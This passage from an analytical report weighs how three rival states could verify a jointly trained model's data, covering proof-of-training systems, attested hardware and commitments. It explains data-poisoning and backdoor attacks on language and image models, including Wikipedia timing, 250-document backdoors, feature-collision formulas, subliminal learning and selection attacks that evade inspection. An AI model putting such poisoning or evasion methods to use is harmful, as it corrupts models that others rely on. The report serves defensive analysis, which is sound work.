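OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, moves the checks to other people's machines. They designed it for a model owner who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, that is, to train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Before training starts, the owner publishes the Merkle roots of the initial model and the dataset on a blockchain, along with the random seeds, the order of the data and every other setting. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and publishes one root for all the saved states and another for the final model. A random number selects the intervals to check only after the provider has published these roots.

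For each selected interval, committee members load the saved state and the data and check each against its published root. They then repeat the training and compare their result with the provider's. Because the replay starts from committed data and ends at a committed state, it links the data to that state, which a dataset root alone does not do.

Su and colleagues compare gradients, the lists of numbers the training algorithm uses to change each weight. They measured how far gradients differ between honest runs on ten types of processor, and for deployment they set the limit on allowed differences at three times those observed. With this limit, the check caught every tested deviation in an interval that the committee examined, including altered inputs and lower numerical precision. Without the threefold margin, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. When they reused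 a limit from one dataset on another, with the margin applied, the check rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals.

They also compared methods on a harder case, in which the provider tries to change selected predictions as much as a given check allows. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, 86% of these attempts succeeded with no check, and the same share succeeded when the only check was a version of the memorization test by Choi and colleagues. None succeeded with the gradient check. The comparison leaves out the retraining that Choi and colleagues recommend, but it confirms that their low-compute test does not protect against targeted changes.

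The low overhead depends on checking only part of the run. Su and colleagues estimate that verification adds 14.3% to the computation for training if a committee of five checks 5% of the run. The estimate is for a million training steps that change only 24.9 million of the model's parameters. Checking 5% of the run leaves a 95% chance that a deviation confined to one interval goes unexamined. The provider therefore pays a deposit, which it loses if a check fails.

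Under OVIG's assumptions, a deposit of about $500 is enough to deter a commercial provider from cheating to save electricity. The formula also counts any private benefit the provider would gain from cheating undetected. With a 5% chance of detection, the deposit must be roughly 21 times that benefit, minus the fee for the job. The three states could not set such a deposit, because nobody can put a price on a backdoor in a rival state's model. They would have to check far more of the training run. They would also need a committee with an honest majority, which is difficult when its three members distrust each other. The committee would see the data, because OVIG does not keep it private during a check.

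### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A state that cannot show its documents to outside inspectors can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing the values. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover commits to the dataset and the weights without revealing them, and shows that the declared training procedure produces those weights from that dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the procedure is public because the verifier needs it to check the proof. The same techniques can also prove that the committed data satisfies a stated condition, but that is a separate task.

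Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work. The prover first rewrites each training step as a very large system of equations between integers. It then commits to all the values in the computation, including the intermediate ones, and shows that they satisfy the equations. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and every entry of the product is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover must reply with a matching answer. For functions that are hard to express as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. If any value is wrong, the proof fails with overwhelming probability.

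The verifier's work takes milliseconds to seconds, but the prover's can take much longer. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, and Liu and Sharma put its time at just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, another system, needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

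In the training and fine-tuning systems that Xia and colleagues review, the largest models have 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA takes between 122 and 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take one data-centre processor 29 days. These proofs are for low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training a model from scratch changes all the weights and usually takes many more steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of its model, so the figure is hard to compare.

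Intermediate values account for much of the computing resources that the proof needs. For one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes only because the system handles one layer at a time. AI processors are also built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, whereas the proofs need exact arithmetic with large integers. The team would have to train with the same rounded arithmetic that the proof uses, because the proof would not apply to weights from an ordinary run.

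Some systems save time by proving only a random sample of the steps, which brings back the problem of unexamined steps. Liang and colleagues save time by proving a result about the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the model's weights, an auditor chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the operations that the prototype covers takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training lasted. Although the paper's title describes this as a proof of training, the proof does not cover the training data. A buyer of such a system should ask exactly what its proofs establish.

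A proof of fine-tuning also starts from an existing model and covers only the training done afterwards. The proof would still be valid if that model already contained a backdoor. The same applies to OVIG and to any log that begins with a downloaded model.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The processor can hash the program it has loaded and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed, producing a signed statement called an attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as assurance that a given output came from running a given program on a given input.

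For the joint project, the three states would agree on a training program and read its source code. The program would compute the root of each share as it loads the data and stop if a root differs from the one in the log. After training, the hardware would sign a statement containing the digest of the program, the three roots and a digest of the final weights. Nobody would have to repeat the training, and the documents could stay encrypted outside the protected environment.

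*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* argues that trusted hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data a trainer used. This is true if the attestation covers only which program ran, since the correct program can train on any folder. The argument is less convincing if the program itself checks the roots and the signed statement includes them. The states would still have to prevent other data from entering the program, for instance through a settings file or a network connection.

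According to Xia and colleagues, trusted hardware is fast, but its users have to trust the manufacturer and the way it built the protected environment. Su and colleagues report that researchers have found ways to attack AI programs in such environments through the surrounding machine. A large training run uses thousands of processors, and all of them, along with the connections between them, would need valid attestations. The state that hosts the machines has the best opportunity to tamper with them. If the manufacturer is a company in state A, then B and C also have to believe that A's government has not obtained the company's keys.

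### Comparing the methods

The overheads in the table fall on different parties and come from different kinds of training, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Added cost | What the verifier relies on | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining | Statistical tests, and full access to data, weights and code | 124 million parameters in their own runs; 1 billion in published checkpoints |
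| Log of every update (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A recording program that the trainer cannot forge | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Replay against published roots (Su and colleagues) | An estimated 14.3% more computation | An honest majority on the committee, and a provider whom fines deter | 4 billion parameters, with only some of them trained |
| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA, reported by Xia and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the duration of each step | Cryptographic assumptions, and a correct translation of training into equations | 13 billion parameters, with only additional weights trained |
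| Attested hardware | Low, according to Xia and colleagues | The manufacturer, and the physical security of the machines | Limited by the hardware rather than by the method |

The tests in the table all used models much smaller than today's leading ones. The zero-knowledge proof requires the least trust, but it takes far too much computation for a corpus of a billion documents. The methods that take less computation all require the states to trust something that a rival might control.

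For a joint project, the most practical choice is probably to combine methods. The states could run an agreed program on attested hardware in a building that all three guard, log every update, and replay a random sample on a second set of machines from another manufacturer. A cheat would have to defeat the hardware and also avoid the replays. The states have an advantage over an outside auditor because they can agree on all of this before training starts, when seeds, checkpoints and logs are easy to arrange. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these records afterwards.

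### What a perfect version would prove

Suppose that someone removes every weakness in the table and builds a proof of training data that is cheap, private and impossible to forge. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers XGBoost models (collections of decision trees, much simpler than language models), gives a precise account of what such a proof guarantees. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the declared training algorithm derives from it. For the joint project, with D as the three shares together, the statement has two parts:

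- c = Com(D, r), which means that D is the dataset behind the published commitment c, with salts r.
- W = Train(D, s), which means that the declared procedure, applied to D with seed s, produces the weights W.

In words, this procedure produced these weights from this dataset. "Train" has to include everything between the committed records and the final weights, such as the initial weights, deduplication and document order.

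If a technician on the training team adds 250 undeclared documents to the run, the resulting weights are no longer Train(D, s), and the team cannot produce a valid proof for them. A perfect proof would expose this integrity failure even if the documents were harmless.

D includes State C's 250 documents. The declared procedure trains on them like any others, so the backdoored weights are exactly Train(D, s) and the proof is valid. If the team had quietly left those documents out of training, the model would be safer, but the proof would not be valid.

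## Why a correct commitment accepts poisoned data

State C's poisoned share passes the check because a commitment scheme has to work for any data. Cryptographers call this property correctness. In the notation used earlier, it means that Open(Com(x, r), x, r) = 1 for every dataset x, including poisoned ones, and all random bits r. Without correctness, B could deliver exactly the data it had committed to and still fail the check.

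### Why a pass is no evidence

Let D₀ be C's share without the 250 documents and D₁ the share with them. A and B want to know which of the two C has delivered. The check cannot help them, for the following reasons:

1. Correctness holds for every dataset, so it holds for both D₀ and D₁.
2. If C commits to D₀ and delivers D₀, the check passes with probability 1. If C commits to D₁ and delivers D₁, the check also passes with probability 1.
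3. A result that is equally likely in both cases gives no reason to favour either.

The last step follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Written with odds, the rule is:

odds of poison after a pass = odds before × P(pass if poisoned) / P(pass if clean)

A correct commitment verifies with probability 1 whether the data is clean or poisoned, so a successful check does not change the odds that the data is poisoned. The same is true of signatures, inclusion proofs and log entries, because software computes them the same way for any bytes.

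A proof of training data changes the odds that the data is poisoned very little. The definition by Choi and colleagues requires the verifier to accept an honest prover with probability at least 1 − δ₁, whatever the dataset contains. Both probabilities in the formula therefore lie between 1 − δ₁ and 1. If δ₁ is 1%, an accepted proof can shift the odds by only about 1% in either direction.

Choi and colleagues had in mind a developer whose data breaks the verifier's rules and who would rather declare other data, because the verifier would recognise the forbidden data. C has no reason to lie and can declare its 250 documents truthfully, because nobody recognises them as harmful.

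No hiding commitment can show whether the data behind it is poisoned. If a program could tell from the published value alone whether C had committed to D₀ or D₁, it could distinguish commitments to two different datasets, which hiding rules out. C could attach a separate proof that its data meets some stated condition, but the parties would then have to write a condition that the 250 documents fail, which requires knowing what poison looks like.

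### What the check removes

Suppose that projects like this one receive 1,000 contributions. Of these, 950 are clean, 20 contain poison from the start, and somebody alters the remaining 30 after the commitment. The numbers are invented, but they show how the check works:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 | 950 |
| Poisoned at source | 20 | 20 |
| Altered after the commitment | 30 | 0 |
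| Total | 1,000 | 970 |
| Share poisoned at source | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the last figure directly:

P(poisoned at source, given a pass) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.95 × 1) = 2/97 ≈ 2.1%

If all 30 alterations were malicious, the check has cut the share of bad contributions from 5% to 2.1%, which is well worth the effort. But it has removed none of the 20 contributions that were poisoned at the source. Their share rises slightly because the total is now smaller, and their ratio to clean contributions stays at 2 to 95.

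Repeating the check does not expose the poisoned data either. If A, B and an outside auditor each recompute every root, the 20 poisoned contributions will pass all three times, because each makes the same comparison. Their agreement is strong evidence only that nobody changed the files.

The example also assumes that attackers don't react to the check. Anyone who can alter the data both before and after the commitment will do it before, once they know that the others compare digests. If everyone behind the 30 alterations did this, all 1,000 contributions would pass and 5% of them would be poisoned. An outsider who can only break into the training team's storage can't act before the commitment. The check therefore achieves less when a project has more to fear from its own members than from outsiders, and in a project of rival states the members are a serious threat.

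### When the hashing happens

The two attacks by Carlini and colleagues, one on each side of the commitment, show in figures how much its timing matters.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested the split-view attack, in which somebody buys expired domains from an image list and replaces the images there. The experiment used LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy, choosing them from domains that were for sale for a total of $1,000. They left the captions alone, since a buyer of domains could not change those. A model they trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. Digests recorded when the list was compiled would have exposed all 1,000 replacements.

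But the digests have to come from the same download that the compilers looked at. COYO-700M, another list, took nearly a year to collect. On release day, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000. If an attacker had bought these domains earlier, and the compilers had downloaded everything again on release day to compute digests, they would have computed digests of the attacker's images, and every later user would have found a match.

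The Wikipedia attack happens before any data is hashed. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. About a third of the edits that volunteers eventually revert stay up for more than an hour, so a well-timed edit has a fair chance of being copied. They used these figures to reach their estimate of 6.5% for the English edition. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison, with a median of 8.2% across languages and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Like the English figure, these rates ignore bans and limits on editing. Still, a state that contributes text in its own language may be supplying a source that is easier to poison than English Wikipedia.

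Delaying the copy, one defence that Carlini and colleagues propose, would do much more good than hashing it. They estimate that volunteers revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a copy delayed by a day would contain about a fifth as much vandalism as one delayed by five minutes.

An attacker can also plant poison in web page comments, without having to time an edit. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that such a comment has a 0.13% chance of passing through crawling and filtering into the final training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages on average to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. The paper's own range is 100,000 to one million pages, which allows for a lower chance of success, and it describes commenting on this scale as feasible with automation.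 A state that collects web pages in good faith could therefore hash poisoned documents without knowing it.

Strict checking of web addresses also rejects harmless data, since pages change for innocent reasons. In the image dataset that Carlini and colleagues downloaded again, a user who rejected every mismatch would have kept only a third of the original. Hardly any of the rejected images could have been malicious. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.08% of the dataset, or about 2,600 images. Such an attack would have caused only about 0.15% of the 1.8 million mismatches. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of one on this dataset and found none.

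The three states avoid this problem by delivering the documents themselves instead of a list of addresses. Innocent mismatches should then be rare, so a mismatch would be worth investigating.

### How few documents it takes

Adding clean text does not necessarily dilute source poisoning, which makes the threat more serious. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on every size of model, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers trained 72 models, with three runs of every combination, including runs of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text.

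Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and with 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model. Within the range they tested, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on their share of the corpus, so A and B should not expect to protect the joint model by contributing more clean documents.

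Souly and colleagues mainly tested backdoors that make a model write gibberish, though, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. In smaller experiments, they also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They say that they explored "a narrow subset of backdoors", and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

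A follow-up suggests that this caution was right. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complicated behaviour in agents, which are models that operate a computer by issuing commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of the test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues ran each of these experiments only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

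The attack worked when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the command at least once on 93% of the prompts, and the later training that turned it into an agent did not remove the backdoor. With the other trigger, the figure was about 10%.

State C's 250 documents might therefore be enough to make the joint model write nonsense but far too few to make it sabotage a computer. However, C supplies a third of a billion documents, so it could include 500,000 poisoned ones. These would make up only 0.15% of its share, and the root would still match.

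The team also cannot rely on ordinary quality tests to reveal poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied how corrupted text affects a model's general quality rather than hidden behaviour. In its experiments, the drop in quality followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A tiny share therefore causes only a tiny drop. But a small fixed number of documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, and a large corpus can contain that many without any measurable drop in quality.

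### A valid signature on a backdoor

Software users have already had this problem with signatures. In early 2024, one of the two maintainers of xz, a compression program that most versions of Linux include, released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines over the internet. The maintainer, who went by Jia Tan, had done useful work on the program for about two years and had the authority to publish new versions. Jia Tan signed both releases with their own key. Anyone who checked the signatures got a correct result, because these were exactly the files Jia Tan had meant to release.

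Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and then found the backdoor by reading the code.

A different integrity check, comparing the release archives with the public source code, might have helped. It would have shown a discrepancy, because one of the malicious files existed only in the archives. But it would not have flagged the rest of the malicious code, which was also in the public source, disguised as test data. State C's documents resemble that disguised code because they are in the declared data and there is no cleaner copy to compare them with.

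### Freezing the evidence

Supporters of commitments can accept all this and still argue that they help against source poisoning. A commitment fixes the record of which data was used, so investigators can scan that data again when better detectors exist. It shows whose contribution contained the poison. The risk of being found out may also deter a state from trying.

The claim about evidence is the strongest. Suppose users notice, a year after training, that the model writes nonsense after a certain phrase. The team searches its copy of the corpus and finds the phrase in 250 documents from C. Without a commitment, C could claim that the team had added them, and nobody could rule this out. A might even have added them to frame C. With C's signed root in the log, the team can publish the 250 documents with their salts and inclusion proofs. The proofs take less than 250 kilobytes and show that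 the documents were in C's share when C signed it. If A had added the documents later, no valid proofs would exist, so the commitment would also protect an innocent C.

The evidence survives only if somebody keeps the data. Nobody can reconstruct a document from a 32-byte root, and without the salts nobody can show that a document belongs under it. If C had let the team use its documents only in encrypted form and then withdrawn them, A and B would have only a digest of documents they could not search. The states therefore need to agree in advance on who stores the shares and the salts, for how long, and who may search them. Storing several terabytes costs little compared with training the model.

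### Scanning again later

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first, whereas the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. A commitment enforces this order. C had to fix its 250 documents without knowing which detectors A and B would have five years later, and it can't swap them for subtler ones in the meantime.

A detector can also help separate poisoned contributions from clean ones, which the commitment check could not do, because the detector's result depends on the content. Suppose a future detector flags 80% of poisoned contributions but also 5% of clean ones, and the team runs it on the 970 contributions that passed. It flags 16 of the 20 poisoned ones and about 48 of the 950 clean ones. The poisoned share drops from 2.1% of all 970 contributions to 0.4% of those not flagged. About three quarters of the flagged contributions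 are clean, so somebody still has to examine them.

A later scan may find the poisoned documents only after the model has been in use for years. Deleting them from the corpus does not remove the backdoor from the weights, so the team would have to retrain the model without them, or at least try to remove the backdoor with further training.

Better detectors may also fail if they look at one contribution at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael, and none of the lists contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael.

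Clarke and colleagues then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model they trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others, so adding clean data had created the backdoor. They suggest that a model can learn to connect the unusual behaviour with the name only if the training data also includes examples that don't mention Michael.

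They found the same pattern with visibly odd data. After training on 600 examples with outdated bird names from an 1838 book, a model wrote like a 19th-century writer in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users raised the figure to 72%.

In the joint project, C might supply the Michael lists and B the ordinary ones. Investigators who trained a test model on C's share alone would conclude that share was harmless. They would have to repeat the training on the whole mixture, which requires every share in its original form. This is a good reason to commit to all the data and keep it, even the contributions that nobody suspects.

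Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in fine-tuning and in a small image classifier, not in the main training of a large language model. They found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. For one of the two language models they tested, the attack worked with a very large number of poisoned examples and no clean ones.

### Whom to blame

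The roots in the log let the team say for certain that the 250 documents came in C's share, but they don't show that C wanted them there.

A valid signature on malicious software can belong to the attacker or to a victim. In the case of xz, the signature led to the account of whoever planted the backdoor, but nobody could identify that person. In 2020, investigators discovered that SolarWinds, an American software company, had signed and distributed updates containing a backdoor. Intruders had inserted it while the company's systems were building the program, shortly before the signing. The United States government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which Russia denied. The signature could not have settled that dispute, because it identified only SolarWinds.

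C can always say that it was a victim, as SolarWinds was, and that a contractor supplied the poisoned documents or somebody planted them in web comments. The other states could require C's suppliers to sign what they deliver, which would help find where the poison entered. But each supplier can blame its own source, and for web data the chain usually ends at an anonymous comment.

The states could also agree that each is responsible for its share regardless of intent. If a share is found to contain poisoned data, its contributor pays for retraining the model, and the others may exclude its data in future. Then A and B would not have to prove what C intended, and C would have a reason to examine its sources carefully. But this rule encourages states to frame each other. If A knows which websites C collects, it can plant poisoned comments there and wait for C to include them in its share and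 sign it. The commitment can't prevent this, because it only stops A from adding documents to C's share after C has signed.

The bird-name and number experiments also show why it can be hard to find the source of a behaviour. A common method is to leave out one contribution at a time, train again, and see whether the behaviour disappears. In the example with Michael, leaving out C's lists removes the behaviour, but so does leaving out B's innocent ones. To tell which of the two caused the problem, the investigators would need to look at what the lists contain or how B and C produced them.

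### When commitments deter

Choi and colleagues assume a covert adversary, meaning a prover who lies only if it is unlikely to be caught. Even an imperfect check can deter such a prover. But their protocol can expose only a false declaration, and C's declaration is true. To deter C, the project needs a credible chance of finding the poison.

A rough calculation shows what the commitment contributes. Let G be what the backdoor is worth to C, and L what C would lose if the others held it responsible. If C keeps the benefit even when the others find out, it is deterred only if

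p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × L > G

where p₁ is the probability that somebody finds the poison, p₂ the probability that they can then trace it to C's share, and p₃ the probability that the others hold C responsible and act on it. Suppose that p₁ is 20% and p₃ is 50%. Without a commitment, C could dispute where the documents came from, so p₂ might also be 50%, and L would have to be more than 20 times G. With a commitment, p₂ is close to 100%, and L only has to be more than 10 times G.

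In this example, the commitment halves the penalty that the others need to threaten. But it does not change p₁, and if nobody can find the poison, the product is zero and no penalty is large enough. Timing also matters, because if C wants to use the backdoor once, in a crisis, it may not care much about being exposed a year later.

A signature could still be weak evidence of good faith if having to sign deters some poisoners. Suppose half of the 20 poisoners in the earlier example withdraw when they learn they have to sign. Then 10 of the 960 contributions that pass the check are poisoned, or about 1%, compared with 2.1% before. The improvement comes entirely from the poisoners who withdrew, not from comparing digests. It also depends on poisoners being afraid of discovery. A state that is sure nobody will recognise its documents would not be deterred, and may even welcome the chance to look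 trustworthy.

The project can influence p₁ by setting aside money for new scans of the stored corpus, announcing a schedule for them before anyone contributes, and giving all three states the right to run their own detectors. A state considering planting poisoned data then has to account for the possibility that its rivals, who have strong reason to look, may find it with detectors that don't exist yet.

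## Testing whether committed data is harmless

A, B and C have to agree which behaviour they want to exclude, and write it down, before anyone can design a test for it. Otherwise, A and B could scan C's stored documents for years and learn little.

### Four kinds of harm

Backdoors are the easiest harm for states to agree about, since no state would openly ask for one. But they are hard to test for, because the testers know neither the trigger nor what it makes the model do.

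A slanted view is harder to agree about. Suppose B and C dispute a border, and C's share of the training data contains 100,000 accurate articles that all present C's side. The model may then treat C's claim as settled. The states could ask the model about the border in several languages and compare its answers with ones they have agreed to accept. B and C may never agree on such answers, but they might settle for a rule that the model must mention both claims.

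Poisoned data can also make a model worse at a task. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter, in which attackers fill spam with words from legitimate messages. A filter trained on this spam starts to treat legitimate mail as spam. The states could look for lost capability by comparing the joint model with one trained without the suspect share. But an average score can hide a narrow loss. Another attack in the same survey makes a speech recogniser mishear one person saying one digit, which would hardly change the average score on a test with thousands of speakers.

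Dangerous knowledge can come from documents that are accurate and honestly labelled. A microbiology paper may help both a doctor and someone trying to make a pathogen more infectious. The states therefore have to decide which topics to exclude, and at what level of detail, before experts can test the model by questioning it.

| Harm | What the parties must agree on | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
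| Backdoor | Which outputs count as misbehaviour | Search the data and the model for triggers |
| Slanted view | The disputed questions and the acceptable answers | Ask the questions in many wordings and languages |
| Lost capability | The tasks that matter and the decline they will tolerate | Compare with a model trained without the share |
| Dangerous knowledge | The excluded topics and level of detail | Have experts question the model, and search the documents |

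A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other three, so a claim that a dataset is "verified safe" means little unless it specifies the harm, the test and the passing threshold.

### Correct labels, harmful images

Most of the tests in the table examine a model, which takes much more resources than reading documents. Reading is not enough because some harmful records look harmless by themselves, as research on image classifiers showed years ago.

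In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a correct label. Goldblum and colleagues trace one version, the feature collision attack, to a 2018 paper by Shafahi and others. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a truck for a car. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a car.
2. They change its pixels slightly, so that it still looks like the same car to a person but a neural network represents it internally almost as it represents the truck.
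3. They add the altered photograph to the training data with the correct label, "car".
4. The classifier learns that images with this internal representation are cars, and then labels the truck as a car too.

To find the altered image, the attacker solves this problem:

x_p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here x_b is the original photograph of the car, x_t is the image of the truck, and f turns an image into the network's internal representation. The first term moves the altered image close to the truck in that representation. The second keeps its pixels close to the original photograph, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

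A reviewer who compares each image with its label will find nothing wrong. The image is harmful only in relation to f, which belongs to the learner, and x_t, which is not in the dataset. This dependence also limits attackers. According to Goldblum and colleagues, feature collision attacks often fail when the attacker does not know the victim's network and training settings.

Later attacks rely less on a single image. Some surround the target with several poisoned images that cause the harm together. Another, Witches' Brew, chooses images so that ordinary training on them also moves the model towards the attacker's goal. It worked against networks trained from scratch on a large image collection, and against a commercial Google service that trains classifiers for customers.

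### Subliminal learning

Language models provide a more recent example. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
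2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In the original study, the teacher and the student were both copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report on the study by the news agency EFE, the student of a teacher that preferred owls named the owl as its favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the student of a teacher without a favourite. EFE adds that students of teachers with harmful tendencies encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) takes its title from one such answer.

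An inspector who read these lists would see only numbers. But evidence for this kind of harm is still limited, because most experiments concern favourite animals. EFE reports that the researchers call these traits simplistic. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) has since transferred specific multi-word phrases by changing the teacher's internal activity directly instead of instructing it.

#### The effect depends on the learner

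The original study found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small language models with 160 million parameters. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When both came from the same model, 97% of students were affected, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial random weights and training data order, 19% were affected, typically by less than one point. The largest rise in that group was 61 points, so these differences weaken the effect but do not rule it out.

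The training method matters just as much. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible low-rank adapter, which adds only a few weights, named it 87% of the time. In these experiments, limiting how far training could move a model strengthened the hidden trait, even though such a limit sounds like a precaution.

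Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is only a by-product of low-rank adapters. That now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* both obtained it without them. Feng and colleagues find that training all the weights requires far more of the teacher's data to produce the effect. The training method still matters, because the same committed dataset, with the same Merkle root, can be almost harmless under one method and harmful under another. The states would have to test the data with the training method they intend to use, and test it again if they change the method.

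The way testers question the model can also hide the trait. Many of the student models that Feng and colleagues trained gave their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday stories. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given that instruction, but in 13% when given no opening instruction, which is close to the 9% for a model that was never trained on the lists.

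#### The effect can belong to the whole dataset

Tang and colleagues also tested which part of the lists carries the trait. They replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. The scrambled lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three versions of their smallest model, and 5% to 36% in a larger family of models. To the extent that the trait lies in these frequencies, no single list contains it, so a reviewer would have to count numbers across the whole dataset and know what counts to expect.

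Harmful data can also be selected from existing records rather than generated by a biased model. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which uses existing collections of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Researchers give a model a hidden instruction and measure how much it strengthens the model's leaning towards the answer already marked as preferred. They train a student model on the pairs with the largest increase, and the student picks up the bias. The harm comes only from the choice of records, and because nobody has altered them, they would all match their digests from the original collection.

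Inspecting C's share section by section would miss this too, just as it would miss the combination of C's and B's lists in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. The danger is greatest when the project fine-tunes a finished base model, because C then has a copy of the learner and can use it as the teacher. C can't do this before the main training run because the learner doesn't exist yet. The states can keep some of this protection during fine-tuning by requiring everyone to commit to their fine-tuning data before they receive the base model. C could still prepare data with another model, but on present evidence the effect would usually be much weaker.

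Each manifest should also declare which model wrote any synthetic documents and what data that model was trained on. Questioning the model is not enough, because its answers may not show how much of a preference it will pass on. Tang and colleagues produced teacher models that had about the same preference for bears but passed on very different amounts of it, depending on whether the preference appeared at the start or the end of the documents they were trained on. The signature on the manifest would at least make C answerable for the declaration.

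### Whether a backdoor can be impossible to find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a determined reviewer with a great deal of computing power can still fail to find a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) summarises their two constructions in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

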